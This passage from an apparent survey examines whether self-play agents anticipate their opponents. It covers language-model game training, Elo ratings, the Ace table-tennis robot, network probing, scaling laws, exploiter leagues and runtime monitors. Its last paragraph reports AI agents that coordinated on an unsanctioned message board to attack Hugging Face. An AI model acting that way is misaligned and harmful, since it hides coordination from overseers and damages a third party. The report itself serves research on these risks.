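The main goal of both projects was to improve reasoning outside games. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%, and Liu and colleagues got the same average when they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The gain was only about 2 points for two models that already had instruction training.

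MARSHAL's model, trained on all three games, improved from 60.7% to 62.8% when it worked alone. It gained more when several copies worked together, rising from 72.5% to 76.0% in a debate and from 79.1% to 82.2% in a cooperative system. The largest gain on any one test in these group settings was 10 points on AIME, a mathematics competition. That test has 30 questions, so 10 points is three more correct answers.

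Yuan and colleagues also provide a partial check of SPIRAL. The SPIRAL model they tested averaged 63.8% on its own, 3 points more than Qwen3-4B, but it was no better than Qwen3-4B at defending as second player in noughts and crosses. Better blocking therefore evidently did not cause its improvement in mathematics.

The two projects' results differ on whether self-play is necessary for these gains. In SPIRAL, training against a fixed Gemini opponent slightly lowered the average. In MARSHAL, the noughts-and-crosses model trained against a fixed opponent averaged 65.9% when working alone, compared with 63.5% for its self-play counterpart.

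*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt, because it found SPIRAL's three games no better than ordinary reasoning problems as a source of reasoning to copy. The researchers had a larger model play the games against itself, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the written responses. This raised Qwen's average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 60.6%, while imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 60.8%. The comparison doesn't test SPIRAL's own method, in which the model learns from winning and losing. With a larger set of invented games, imitation raised the average to 62.5%, and subsequent self-play raised it to 64.9%.

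Some gains on such tests may come from the way a model presents its answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied four models trained on problems with checkable answers. On multiple-choice tests outside the subject of their training, 82% of the apparent gain came from writing the answer where the scoring program looked for it. Lyu didn't examine SPIRAL or MARSHAL. The same effect could explain part of their multiple-choice gains, but Lyu found almost no sign of it on mathematics questions with free-form answers, where SPIRAL made some of its largest gains.

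### A threatened diagonal

Suppose that a trained model plays O in this position and it is O's turn:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X | | O |
| **Middle** | | X | |
| **Bottom** | | | |

X will complete the diagonal on the next move unless O takes the bottom-right corner. O can't win immediately, so this is the only move that doesn't lose to correct play. A model might write the following justification, invented here for illustration:

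> X has the top-left corner and the centre. If I leave the bottom-right corner open, X wins next turn, so I'll play there.

Taken at face value, this clearly shows anticipation, because the model identifies the opponent's next move and what it would achieve, then chooses a reply before it happens. But the corner also gives O two marks in the right-hand column, so a model that only tried to build its own lines might choose the same square without considering the threat.

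Yuan and colleagues print a less specific justification from a real game. Playing second, the model writes that it should "prioritize blocking the X marks" from forming a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. They present this as evidence that the model understands its role. However, the excerpt doesn't identify a threatened square, and its list of lines repeats the wording of the rules in the prompt, so the model could have written it in almost any position.

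SPIRAL used another language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker. By late in training, 78% of the reasoning included a calculation of expected gains and losses. The analysis focused on games that the model won, so it provides little evidence of how often the same reasoning came before a loss. It also covers only what the model wrote, and a written calculation may not have determined the move.

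In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on noughts-and-crosses positions labelled with the best moves, then tested them on boards that can't arise in legal play. The networks' internal numbers separated these boards perfectly from legal ones, but the models still chose ordinary moves on them. This is a reason not to assume that a model will act on a threat just because its network has registered it, though the result doesn't concern the written reasoning.

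They also compared the models' choices on boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. The models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. Many positions have several good moves, so a mismatch isn't always an error. But the position above has only one, and a model that has worked out the threat should find it however the board is rotated or reflected.

Another test is to edit the reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a procedure that removes the reasoning about one candidate move, then lets the model continue from the rest. In the example, a researcher could delete the sentence about X winning. If the model then played elsewhere, the sentence probably contributed to the block. If it still took the corner, the sentence wasn't necessary, but the model might have worked out the threat again, in writing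 or internally.

### Knowing how to block before the first game

Even if the written reason did produce the move, the model may have learned the reason from people. "When your opponent has two in a row, take the third square" is some of the first advice people give about noughts and crosses. A model can repeat that advice and apply it correctly without having discovered it through competition.

Blocking in these games is therefore "without explicit design" only in the sense that no reward specified it. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents of 2019, the models had human accounts of blocking to learn from, and the rules of noughts and crosses make it essential. Self-play may have made the models more reliable at using what they already knew. MARSHAL's better results as second player are consistent with this, as is the strong performance of the instruction-tuned model that had no SPIRAL training.

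Changing the rules would help separate recall from reasoning. Suppose completing a line now loses the game. In the same position, O should leave the bottom-right corner open, because X can't safely use it. A model that recalls the usual advice would take the corner anyway. Neither SPIRAL nor MARSHAL includes this test.

In *GameSmith*, Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games and changed the rules of existing ones, for example by forbidding the centre square on the first move. A model can't have read strategy guides for the new games, but it may still recognise familiar ideas in them, especially since another language model wrote the rules. The published scores measure reasoning on other tests, so they don't show whether the models learned to block in the new games.

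## How to test whether an agent anticipates its opponent

A player can win without anticipating its opponent. In the penalty game, the equilibrium keeper holds every striker to 61% without watching any of them, so its record is not evidence of anticipation. To test for anticipation, researchers need to know when the agent starts to move, what it was responding to, and preferably what its network was computing at the time.

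### One number for many opponents

Most projects report a win rate or an *Elo rating*, a measure of strength that Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts each result from the difference between the two players' ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

A player who leads by 400 rating points is favored ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes by 16 or 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. With a multiplier of 32, a player who had a 75% chance of winning gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss.

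Suppose three soccer agents form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 90% of their games. Each agent wins half its games overall, so Elo rates all three equally and wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. If an exact copy of B joins the tournament, A has two opponents it usually beats and C has two it usually loses to. A's rating then settles about 72 points above B's, and C's about 72 points below. Elo now gives A a 70% chance of beating C, even though C wins 90% of their games. Tournaments between saved versions of one agent contain many such near-copies.

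Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe both problems and give a real cycle from Go. It involves a program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs get two of the three winners wrong:

| Match | Actual win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction | Extended rating's prediction |
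|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The extended rating gives each player two more numbers. If A's are a₁ and a₂ and B's are b₁ and b₂, the prediction for A against B includes the extra term a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If three players' numbers are the coordinates of points spaced evenly around a circle, each player can have an advantage over the next, which a single scale doesn't allow.

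Such cycles seem to be normal in real games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that games such as noughts and crosses, chess, Go and StarCraft II contain extremely long ones. It compares a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, so ratings should mislead most for players of intermediate skill.

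*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) finds that for many players in real games, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. But Elo can get the margins wrong. If A beats B at odds of nine to one and B beats C at the same odds, Elo predicts that A will beat C at 81 to one, which may not match real results. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as mixtures of ordered and cyclic parts, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses a mathematical method to split any table of results into these two parts. This requires the whole table, so publishing the results of every pairing is much more useful than publishing a rating, although even the whole table records only who won.

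### Ace, the table-tennis robot that seems to wait for the ball

Statistics on individual shots come closer to showing how an agent wins. Ace, a robot arm from Sony AI, has played table tennis against some very good players, and several have described what it felt like.

In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had trained for over ten years, and lost both matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 games in the elite matches and one of seven in the professional matches. Sony AI then retrained Ace and improved its hardware. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once, including Miu Hirano, formerly fifth in the world.

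It isn't clear that Ace learned by competing. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, says in the company's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that the robot plays against itself, but the more technical descriptions sound more like practice at returning shots than self-play. Simulated practice starts from recorded human play, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. The network learns to return balls from a set of shots, to which the team later added shots from real matches.

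In the original matches, the humans' winning shots tended to be stronger than their average shot, while Ace's winning shots were much like its others. Techlicious calls Ace's winning and other shots "statistically identical", but finding no difference in a few matches doesn't prove there is none. It also reports that rallies against Ace lasted five shots on average, compared with 3.9 between humans, and concludes that Ace keeps returning the ball until the other player makes a mistake.

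This should make spectators careful about reading tactics into Ace's shots. When a person suddenly hits harder and wins the point, it is reasonable to think that they saw an opening, but Ace's speed and spin are not comparable evidence of a decision. Its variety is at least partly random, because the 2026 version samples during a match from nine skills, which combine three directions with three kinds of spin. A spectator could easily mistake two unrelated draws for a set-up and a finish. Ace might still choose its placement or timing tactically, which statistics on speed and spin wouldn't reveal. But Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that the work so far has mostly concerned skill and that tactics and strategy still need to improve.

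Hirano said that wherever she played the ball, "it felt like it was already waiting there". Ace's reaction time explains much of this impression, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of anticipation. Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds and an elite human in about 230. In the extra 210 milliseconds or so, a ball travelling at 20 metres a second covers more than 4 metres, which is longer than the table. Ace can therefore wait to see where the ball is going and still arrive early, while a human has to guess from the opponent's movements.

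Sony AI had also added a reward for moving to a good hitting position in advance, so this behaviour wasn't emergent in the usual sense. The reward concerned the flight of the ball, which Ace does seem to predict well. Predicting which shot Hirano will choose is another matter. Sony AI describes the policy as working from the ball's position, speed and spin. If it gets no information about the opponent's body, it can't predict a shot before the racket meets the ball. (Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, writes that the cameras also track the opponent and the racket, though that doesn't mean the policy uses them.)

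In one rally, the ball clipped the net and changed course, and the table tennis robot Ace altered its swing and returned it. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) treats this as evidence that the controller copes with rare situations, which seems right. But nobody could have predicted the bounce, so the return is evidence of quick reactions rather than anticipation. A useful measure of anticipation would be how often Ace starts toward the correct side before the opponent hits the ball.

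### Changing the opponent and nothing else

In an ordinary match, the ball, the opponent and the agent all move at once, so it's hard to tell which of them the agent is responding to. A controlled test changes only one of them.

Moving the opponent shows whether its position affects the agent's behavior, as in the soccer robots' set pieces. Freezing the opponent removes its motion as a possible cue, and the soccer robot still covered its goal in that test. Hiding the opponent shows whether the agent needs to see it. The humanoid runner, for example, did better against its adversary when the adversary was hidden. To hide the opponent, replacing its position in the agent's input with an ordinary but uninformative one is better than using zeros, which may themselves disrupt the network.

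Replacing the opponent is harder to do in a controlled way, because if the new opponent moves differently, the ball soon moves differently too. One solution is to replay a recorded opponent, whose movements don't depend on what the agent does, and change the recording only at the moment of interest. Transfer tests like those in hide-and-seek change the task instead, so they measure how flexible a skill is.

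All these tests measure only the agent's behavior. If a keeper moves left whenever a striker's right leg swings a certain way, it may be estimating where the ball will go, or it may only have learned to respond to that swing with that movement. Both can produce the same behavior over any number of kicks.

### What the critic expects

Value maps from robot soccer and drone racing show that a critic can rate a position highly or poorly because of something that hasn't happened yet. But the policy plays without the critic, so these maps alone don't show that the agent anticipates its opponent.

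The critic and the policy can also have different information. Ace's critic, like the one in hide-and-seek, had perfect information about the simulation, while the policy got only realistic sensor readings. A map from such a critic might correctly show danger that the policy can't detect. The velocity test proposed for the soccer robots would show whether the policy's actions follow the map.

### Reading the network in Capture the Flag

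In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) examined the inside of the policy's own network. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a version of Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a player who gets tagged drops any flag and reappears at base after a delay. The agents received only the screen image and the points they scored. Thirty of them trained together on randomly generated maps for about 450,000 games. Each had its own reward weights for 13 kinds of event, and an evolutionary process replaced weaker agents with modified copies of stronger ones.

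The researchers wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and took the true answers from the game's software. They tried to predict each answer from the agent's internal state with *logistic regression*, which multiplies each internal number by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. A simple model used this way is called a *probe*. If a probe predicted the answers to a question accurately, they counted the agent as knowing the answer.

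The probe scored 91% at detecting when both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70% when applied to an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen moment when this was true above a randomly chosen moment when it was false, so guessing would give 50%. The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and their teammates. After 45,000 games, information about whether the agent's teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons. By around 200,000 games, it was concentrated in one neuron that was active only when the teammate held the flag.

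Using an idea from research on mice, the researchers had a program sort short stretches of play into 32 groups without being told what to look for, then worked out what each group contained. Camping in the opponent's base appeared early. Following a teammate became common halfway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base was most prominent near the end, as the agents' evolved penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. Simulated soccer teams also learned to defend late, while their penalty for conceding was rising. In this study, though, the researchers could count the behaviour, which is better than relying on videos.

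The researchers also dealt with a problem like Ace's. Their agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds and hit with 80% of their tags, while humans took 559 milliseconds and hit with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than humans did. Adding an artificial delay would be the equivalent check for anticipation, because the agents could no longer rely on waiting and reacting.

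The probes are weaker evidence about opponents than they appear. One predicts whether the agent will soon be in the opponent's base, which depends largely on what the agent itself is about to do. A probe for "the opponent will attack from the left" could succeed by reading only the current position. If 70% of attacks from a certain position go left, a probe that always predicts left there will be right 70% of the time. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use to choose actions, as with the language models that internally distinguished impossible noughts-and-crosses boards but played on them as usual.

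### Editing the network and watching the move change

You can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that learned through self-play. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. The researchers studied the network alone, so any looking ahead had to happen inside it.

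Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, which makes it easy to edit. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on one position and again on a slightly altered one, then copies the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, those numbers mattered to its choice. Jenner and colleagues tried this on tactical puzzles with one clear best line of play. They found that the squares where later moves in the line would land were unusually important, and that parts of the network carry information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela had found a single best line.

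The 92% figure alone might reflect only that positions good for one move tend to be good for another. Together with the patching, it is fair evidence that the network picks its current move partly because of a later one.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to see whether look-ahead fails on them or runs normally but doesn't determine the move. It concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead. This complicates every behavioural test, because a keeper could likewise predict where the shot is going and still not move.

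In forcing puzzles like these, the opponent has little choice, so Leela's network anticipates the best reply rather than the habits of a particular player. Ataraxos had the same limitation when it simulated its opponent by choosing the moves it would make itself.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no way to simulate the results of its actions. They first used probes to find concepts that a planner would need. They then traced how plans formed in the agent's internal numbers, and edited those numbers to confirm that its behaviour changed. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time to compute, which is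 another sign of planning. Its method resembled a search that runs forward from the present and backward from the goal at the same time.

Ordinary training can produce a habit, as the arithmetic for the locked ramp showed, but Bush and colleagues' result means that it can also produce something more like a plan. This weakens the argument that the defences of the hide-and-seek agents and the soccer robots must be habits because nobody built in any planning. Only examining the particular network can settle which it learned. Sokoban has no opponent, so the result is not evidence that agents anticipate one.

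Editing a network by copying numbers into it can put it in a state it would never reach in play, and it may then play badly for reasons unrelated to the information the researcher meant to change. So a drop in performance alone doesn't show that the agent uses that information. If the edit replaces "shot to the left" with "shot to the right", a keeper that relies on that estimate should dive right, and edits of the same size elsewhere in the network should not have this effect.

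### Looking for the opponent that wins most

Training an attacker against the frozen agent tests for a different weakness. The attacker's winnings give only a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, as was the case with Solly, the Liar's Poker program.

That limit can be very misleading. Take the keeper that always guards left, and suppose that the attacker has only half learned to exploit it and still sends half of its shots left. It scores

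0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%,

which is below the fair value of 61%. The keeper appears to have no weakness at all, when a striker that always shot right would score 90%.

In Capture the Flag, the attackers were two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely and played continuously against a fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of their games and drew 6.3%. Both sides have equal chances in this game, and the testers never found a way to do better than break even. Twelve hours is a serious attempt for people, but it is far less practice than the 20 million steps the humanoid runner's attacker had. Ace's professional opponents had even less practice against it, because each was facing it for the first time.

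An agent's exploitability doesn't reveal whether it anticipates its opponent. The equilibrium keeper has low exploitability without anticipating, while the humanoid runner has high exploitability but may have lost precisely because it was predicting.

### Testing one claim

A test of whether a simulated goalkeeper blocks shots by predicting them has to rule out that the keeper could be reacting to the ball after the striker kicks it, or picking a side early and sometimes being right.

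The first step is to measure the keeper's reaction time by firing balls at random from a point with no striker in view. A correct movement that starts sooner after the kick than this must depend on something that happened before it. The striker in the test should aim at each corner equally often, or a keeper that always dives left would look clever against a striker that prefers that side. The simulator can then save a run-up and continue it in different ways:

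| Change | Keeper that reacts | Keeper that guesses early | Keeper that predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the game just before the kick | Still in the middle | Has moved, to the correct side half of the time | Has moved, usually to the correct side |
| Run-up for a left shot, but the ball goes right | Goes right | Goes to whichever side it had picked | Starts to the left |
| Hide the striker until the kick | Saves as many as before | Saves as many as before | Saves fewer |

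The second row is probably the most informative, because a keeper that predicts does *worse* there than one that reacts. But a keeper that only mirrors the striker's position could seem to predict in all three rows. The researcher can rule this out by using pairs of run-ups in which the striker and the ball are in the same places and only the swing of the leg differs.

Ten trials are too few, because a keeper that chooses sides by coin toss is right at least eight times in about 5% of ten-kick tests. Reliably telling a keeper that is right 60% of the time from one that is right half the time takes around 200 kicks. That many kicks are easy to run in a simulator but take a long day with a real robot.

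These controls could establish that the keeper uses the run-up, but testing whether it moves as it does because it predicts the shot requires examining the network's internal activity. The researcher would train a probe to read the intended corner from that activity before the kick, and compare it with an equally simple probe trained only on the keeper's raw observations. If both do equally well, the network may just be passing along the angle of the kicker's leg. If the first probe does clearly better, the researcher can change the network's estimate of the corner from left to right, leave the observations unchanged, and see whether the keeper now goes right.

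A keeper that passes the other tests may still not adapt to a particular striker's habits. A further test compares its responses to identical run-ups by two strikers, one that has shot left ten times in a row and one that has shot right ten times. A keeper without memory, like the first soccer robot's policy, can't respond to the difference, though it could pass every other test here.

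## What can be predicted when a trained agent meets a new opponent

An agent trained as a goalkeeper may anticipate every striker it trained with and still meet one that kicks in a way it has never seen. Its designers can predict fairly well how many goals it will concede if the new striker resembles the old ones, and they can often guess the goalkeeper's broad tactics from the rules and the reward. It is much harder to predict what kind of shot will beat it, and searching for such shots in advance takes a lot of work and is never complete.

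### Strength grows predictably, up to a point

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates performance to resources, such as network size or training computation. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for one in AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns from games against itself (self-play) and guides a search through possible moves. They trained networks of many sizes on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate, and repeated each run with six random seeds.

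If agent A's network has N_A parameters and agent B's has N_B, the score that A can expect against B, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + (N_B/N_A)^α).

The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. The same formula worked for training computation, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. Neumann and Gros also derived rough exponents from other groups' results, including those for the simulated humanoid soccer teams of 2021. The exponents imply these scores:

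| Game | Resource | Exponent | Score with twice as much | Score with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 65% | 88% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Hex, on small boards | Training computation | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Humanoid soccer | Training experience | about 0.5 | 59% | 76% |

The size exponent applies to networks trained until they stop improving, and the computation exponent to networks of the best size for their computing budget. The networks were small, with layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and the trend flattened as they approached perfect play. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponent for Hex is so much larger, so a designer with a new game would have to measure the exponent on small agents first, and the trend might not continue for larger ones.

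Larger networks do not always make stronger agents. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on Checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size as usual, then fell past a certain size, so a law fitted to the smaller Checkers agents would have wrongly predicted the strength of the larger ones. The larger Oware networks evaluated late positions better and openings worse, and the largest one improved at openings early in training before getting worse again. In both games pieces leave the board, so many different games end in the same few positions, and these make up much of the training data. Neumann and Gros suspect that large networks learn these easy endings at the expense of the openings, but they have not established the mechanism.

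*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the same kind of formula beyond two-player games to agents that train alone, by comparing their results as if they had played each other. Extra strength eventually stops mattering against human opponents. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a chess engine beyond a certain level can already beat any human.

All these laws describe games within a group of similar agents. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that ratings from players with a narrow set of strategies may not hold against other opponents. They checked this in Connect Four by matching their agents against a perfect solver and versions of it weakened with random moves. The exponent was almost the same. This is good evidence that the agents had learned Connect Four in general, but none of the weakened solvers was designed to exploit a particular agent's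 mistakes. The retrained program in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, for example, still lost 81% of its games to a new attacker, and a scaling law based on games between similar programs would not have predicted that.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

For some games, theory provides a promise that covers every possible opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(π, σ) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ. If π\* and σ\* form a Nash equilibrium and v is the value of the game, then

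u(π\*, σ) ≥ u(π\*, σ\*) = v for every σ.

If some σ pushed the payoff below v, the opponent would gain by switching to it from σ\*, so the pair would not have been an equilibrium. The agent's average payoff is therefore at least v against any opponent, however clever or unforeseen. This *minimax guarantee* covers only the average over many games, and v may be low. In the penalty game, for example, the equilibrium keeper still concedes 61% of kicks.

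Trained agents seldom have an exact equilibrium strategy. With an approximate one, an agent's average result can fall below the game's value, v, by at most the strategy's exploitability, but in a large game nobody can calculate that number. Good results in self-play don't put a limit on it either. Suppose a game is a draw with correct play, and an agent plays perfectly except in one kind of position, from which it always loses. If that position comes up once in 10,000 games of self-play, the flaw lowers the agent's average score by only 0.0001 points a game, which gives training almost no signal to correct it. But an opponent who can steer every game into that position wins every game, so the agent is as exploitable as it could be.

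With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium strategy, and if all three players do it, each averages zero. But if two of them always choose heads, the player tossing the coin matches them half the time and gains nothing, and loses 2 points the other half, for an average loss of 1. That player is still using the equilibrium strategy and loses only because the other two stopped using theirs.

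When agents' interests partly overlap, a trained agent can also fail because its new opponent follows a different convention. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, and self-play may settle on either. A driver trained only with copies of itself can follow its own convention perfectly and still collide with a car that follows the other. The minimax guarantee doesn't help, because it depends on whatever hurts one player helping the other, and a collision hurts both.

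### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

The result of a contest can be easier to predict than the play, according to a well-known argument that goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves, but they knew it would steer the game toward a win. As a program gets stronger, its programmers should become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this limit applies only to prediction without a machine's help, since a programmer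 can always run the program and see what it does.

The argument rules out predicting every move that matters, but much can still be predicted. A beginner can foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Broad tactics in physical games are often even easier to predict, because there are a limited number of ways to stop a ball from reaching a goal. The designers of Gran Turismo Sophy expected a penalty for losing ground to encourage defensive driving, and it did. A designer who lists what the rules allow and what the reward encourages will usually include blocking.

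Such lists tend to miss tactics that depend on properties of the environment that the designer hasn't noticed, as with the seekers that surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, for example, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars through self-play and penalised them for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane that enters the junction, so some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line, and continue through the junction without a penalty. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed by hand. They note that an earlier project, Gigaflow, had very few red-light violations, although as far as they know its reward was similar. So even a designer who had spotted the loophole could not have been sure that the cars would use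 it.

An agent could find this trick without being a better driver than its designers. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky says that an agent may surprise people because it searches among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. He also limits the claim to a particular *domain*. A novice can't predict what a strong chess program will play, but can be quite sure that it won't knock the board over, because it can only output moves. A simulator with realistic physics gives an agent far more freedom than a chessboard does, so its designers are less able to list everything the agent might do.

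The prediction that the stronger player will probably win also has exceptions. It depends on strength carrying over from one opponent to the next, which doesn't happen in games with cycles and didn't happen with the humanoid runner.

### The same training, different tactics

Designers could learn a lot about tactics by running the same training several times, but few projects report such comparisons in detail. The available evidence suggests that the broad course of learning repeats while the details vary. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through the same phases in each of three runs, but the players that Bansal and colleagues trained often behaved somewhat differently when only the random seed changed.

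The design of the network may also matter. Sisask and colleagues trained two types of network with the same rewards on the same map. On one set of test routes, the first type left the road more than four times as often as the second but ran about half as many red lights, so watching one type fail would have given a poor idea of how the other would fail. The difference may not come from the design alone, because the first type had much more driving experience, 630 simulated years compared with 57, and completed less of each route.

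Changing an agent's reward usually shifts its tactics in the expected direction, but not always. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a single driving policy that takes its reward weights as an input, so they could make it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. As expected, the policy collided most often and reached its goals most often when set to drive aggressively. But it collided slightly more often on the cautious setting than on the normal one. The researchers think that hesitating in dense traffic can cause trouble.

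### Searching for failures before an opponent does

Designers who can't list an agent's failures in advance can train other agents to look for them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt, the league in which DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained in the league, which had three kinds of agent. The *main agents* were meant to beat every opponent. The *main exploiters* trained only to beat the current main agents, and the *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

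An exploiter can rely entirely on an early attack that any prepared opponent would stop, because it doesn't have to be a good all-round player. If the attack works, the main agents then play against frozen copies of that exploiter until they learn to stop it. The league periodically reset its exploiters so that they would search for new strategies. Self-play alone might never have produced these opponents, since it gives an agent little reward for a strategy that its own copies can beat.

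Nine of the twelve agents in training at any time were exploiters, so most of the computing went into opponents used only for training. The main agents reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played on the public server under anonymous accounts, so their opponents had little chance to study them and repeat a trick that worked. An earlier version of AlphaStar lost to a repeated trick in January 2019. The professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz had lost five games to AlphaStar, but in a live match he kept threatening its base with a small force in a flying transport. AlphaStar repeatedly pulled its army back to defend, and he used the time to build a stronger army and won.

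People have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2. In 2017, an agent that had beaten top professionals one against one lost to players who lured its computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map while their own soldiers wore down its tower. OpenAI's later five-player system trained about 80% of the time against its current version and the rest against older ones, with no exploiters. It beat the world champions in 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. The overall loss rate of 0.6% is therefore a poor guide to how the system would do against a team that has found a way to win.

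Adversarial testing can take little computation compared with training the agent, as it did for the humanoid runner. Fixing the weaknesses takes more computation than finding them, and each repaired agent must be tested against a new attacker.

Another approach is to leave the agent unchanged and monitor it for unfamiliar situations, so that something safer can take over. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of the dangerous encounters and 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 encounters, the monitor raises 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Five per cent may be optimistic, since harmless random opponents put the humanoid runner's network into states nearly as unusual as the adversary did. The agent also needs something safe to do after an alarm, which is harder for a drone in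 the middle of a race than for a car, which can often slow down.

Distelzweig and colleagues tried a related safeguard that checks where an action leads instead of how familiar the situation is. A rule-based planner drives whenever it can find an acceptable path. If all 15 of its candidate paths fail, a policy trained through self-play proposes actions, and the system simulates the most promising ones for one second before choosing. On a set of difficult test scenarios, the combined system scored 97.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 90 for the learned policy alone, but it covered an average of 44% of its route instead of 70%. On routine scenarios, the collision-avoidance score rose from 91 to 98 with almost no loss of progress.

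### From games to traffic

Deployed systems rarely face a single opponent with fixed rules and opposite interests. Unexpected behavior in these settings can involve cooperation as well as conflict. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident did not involve training in a competitive game, so it is not direct evidence of how agents trained that way will treat a new opponent.

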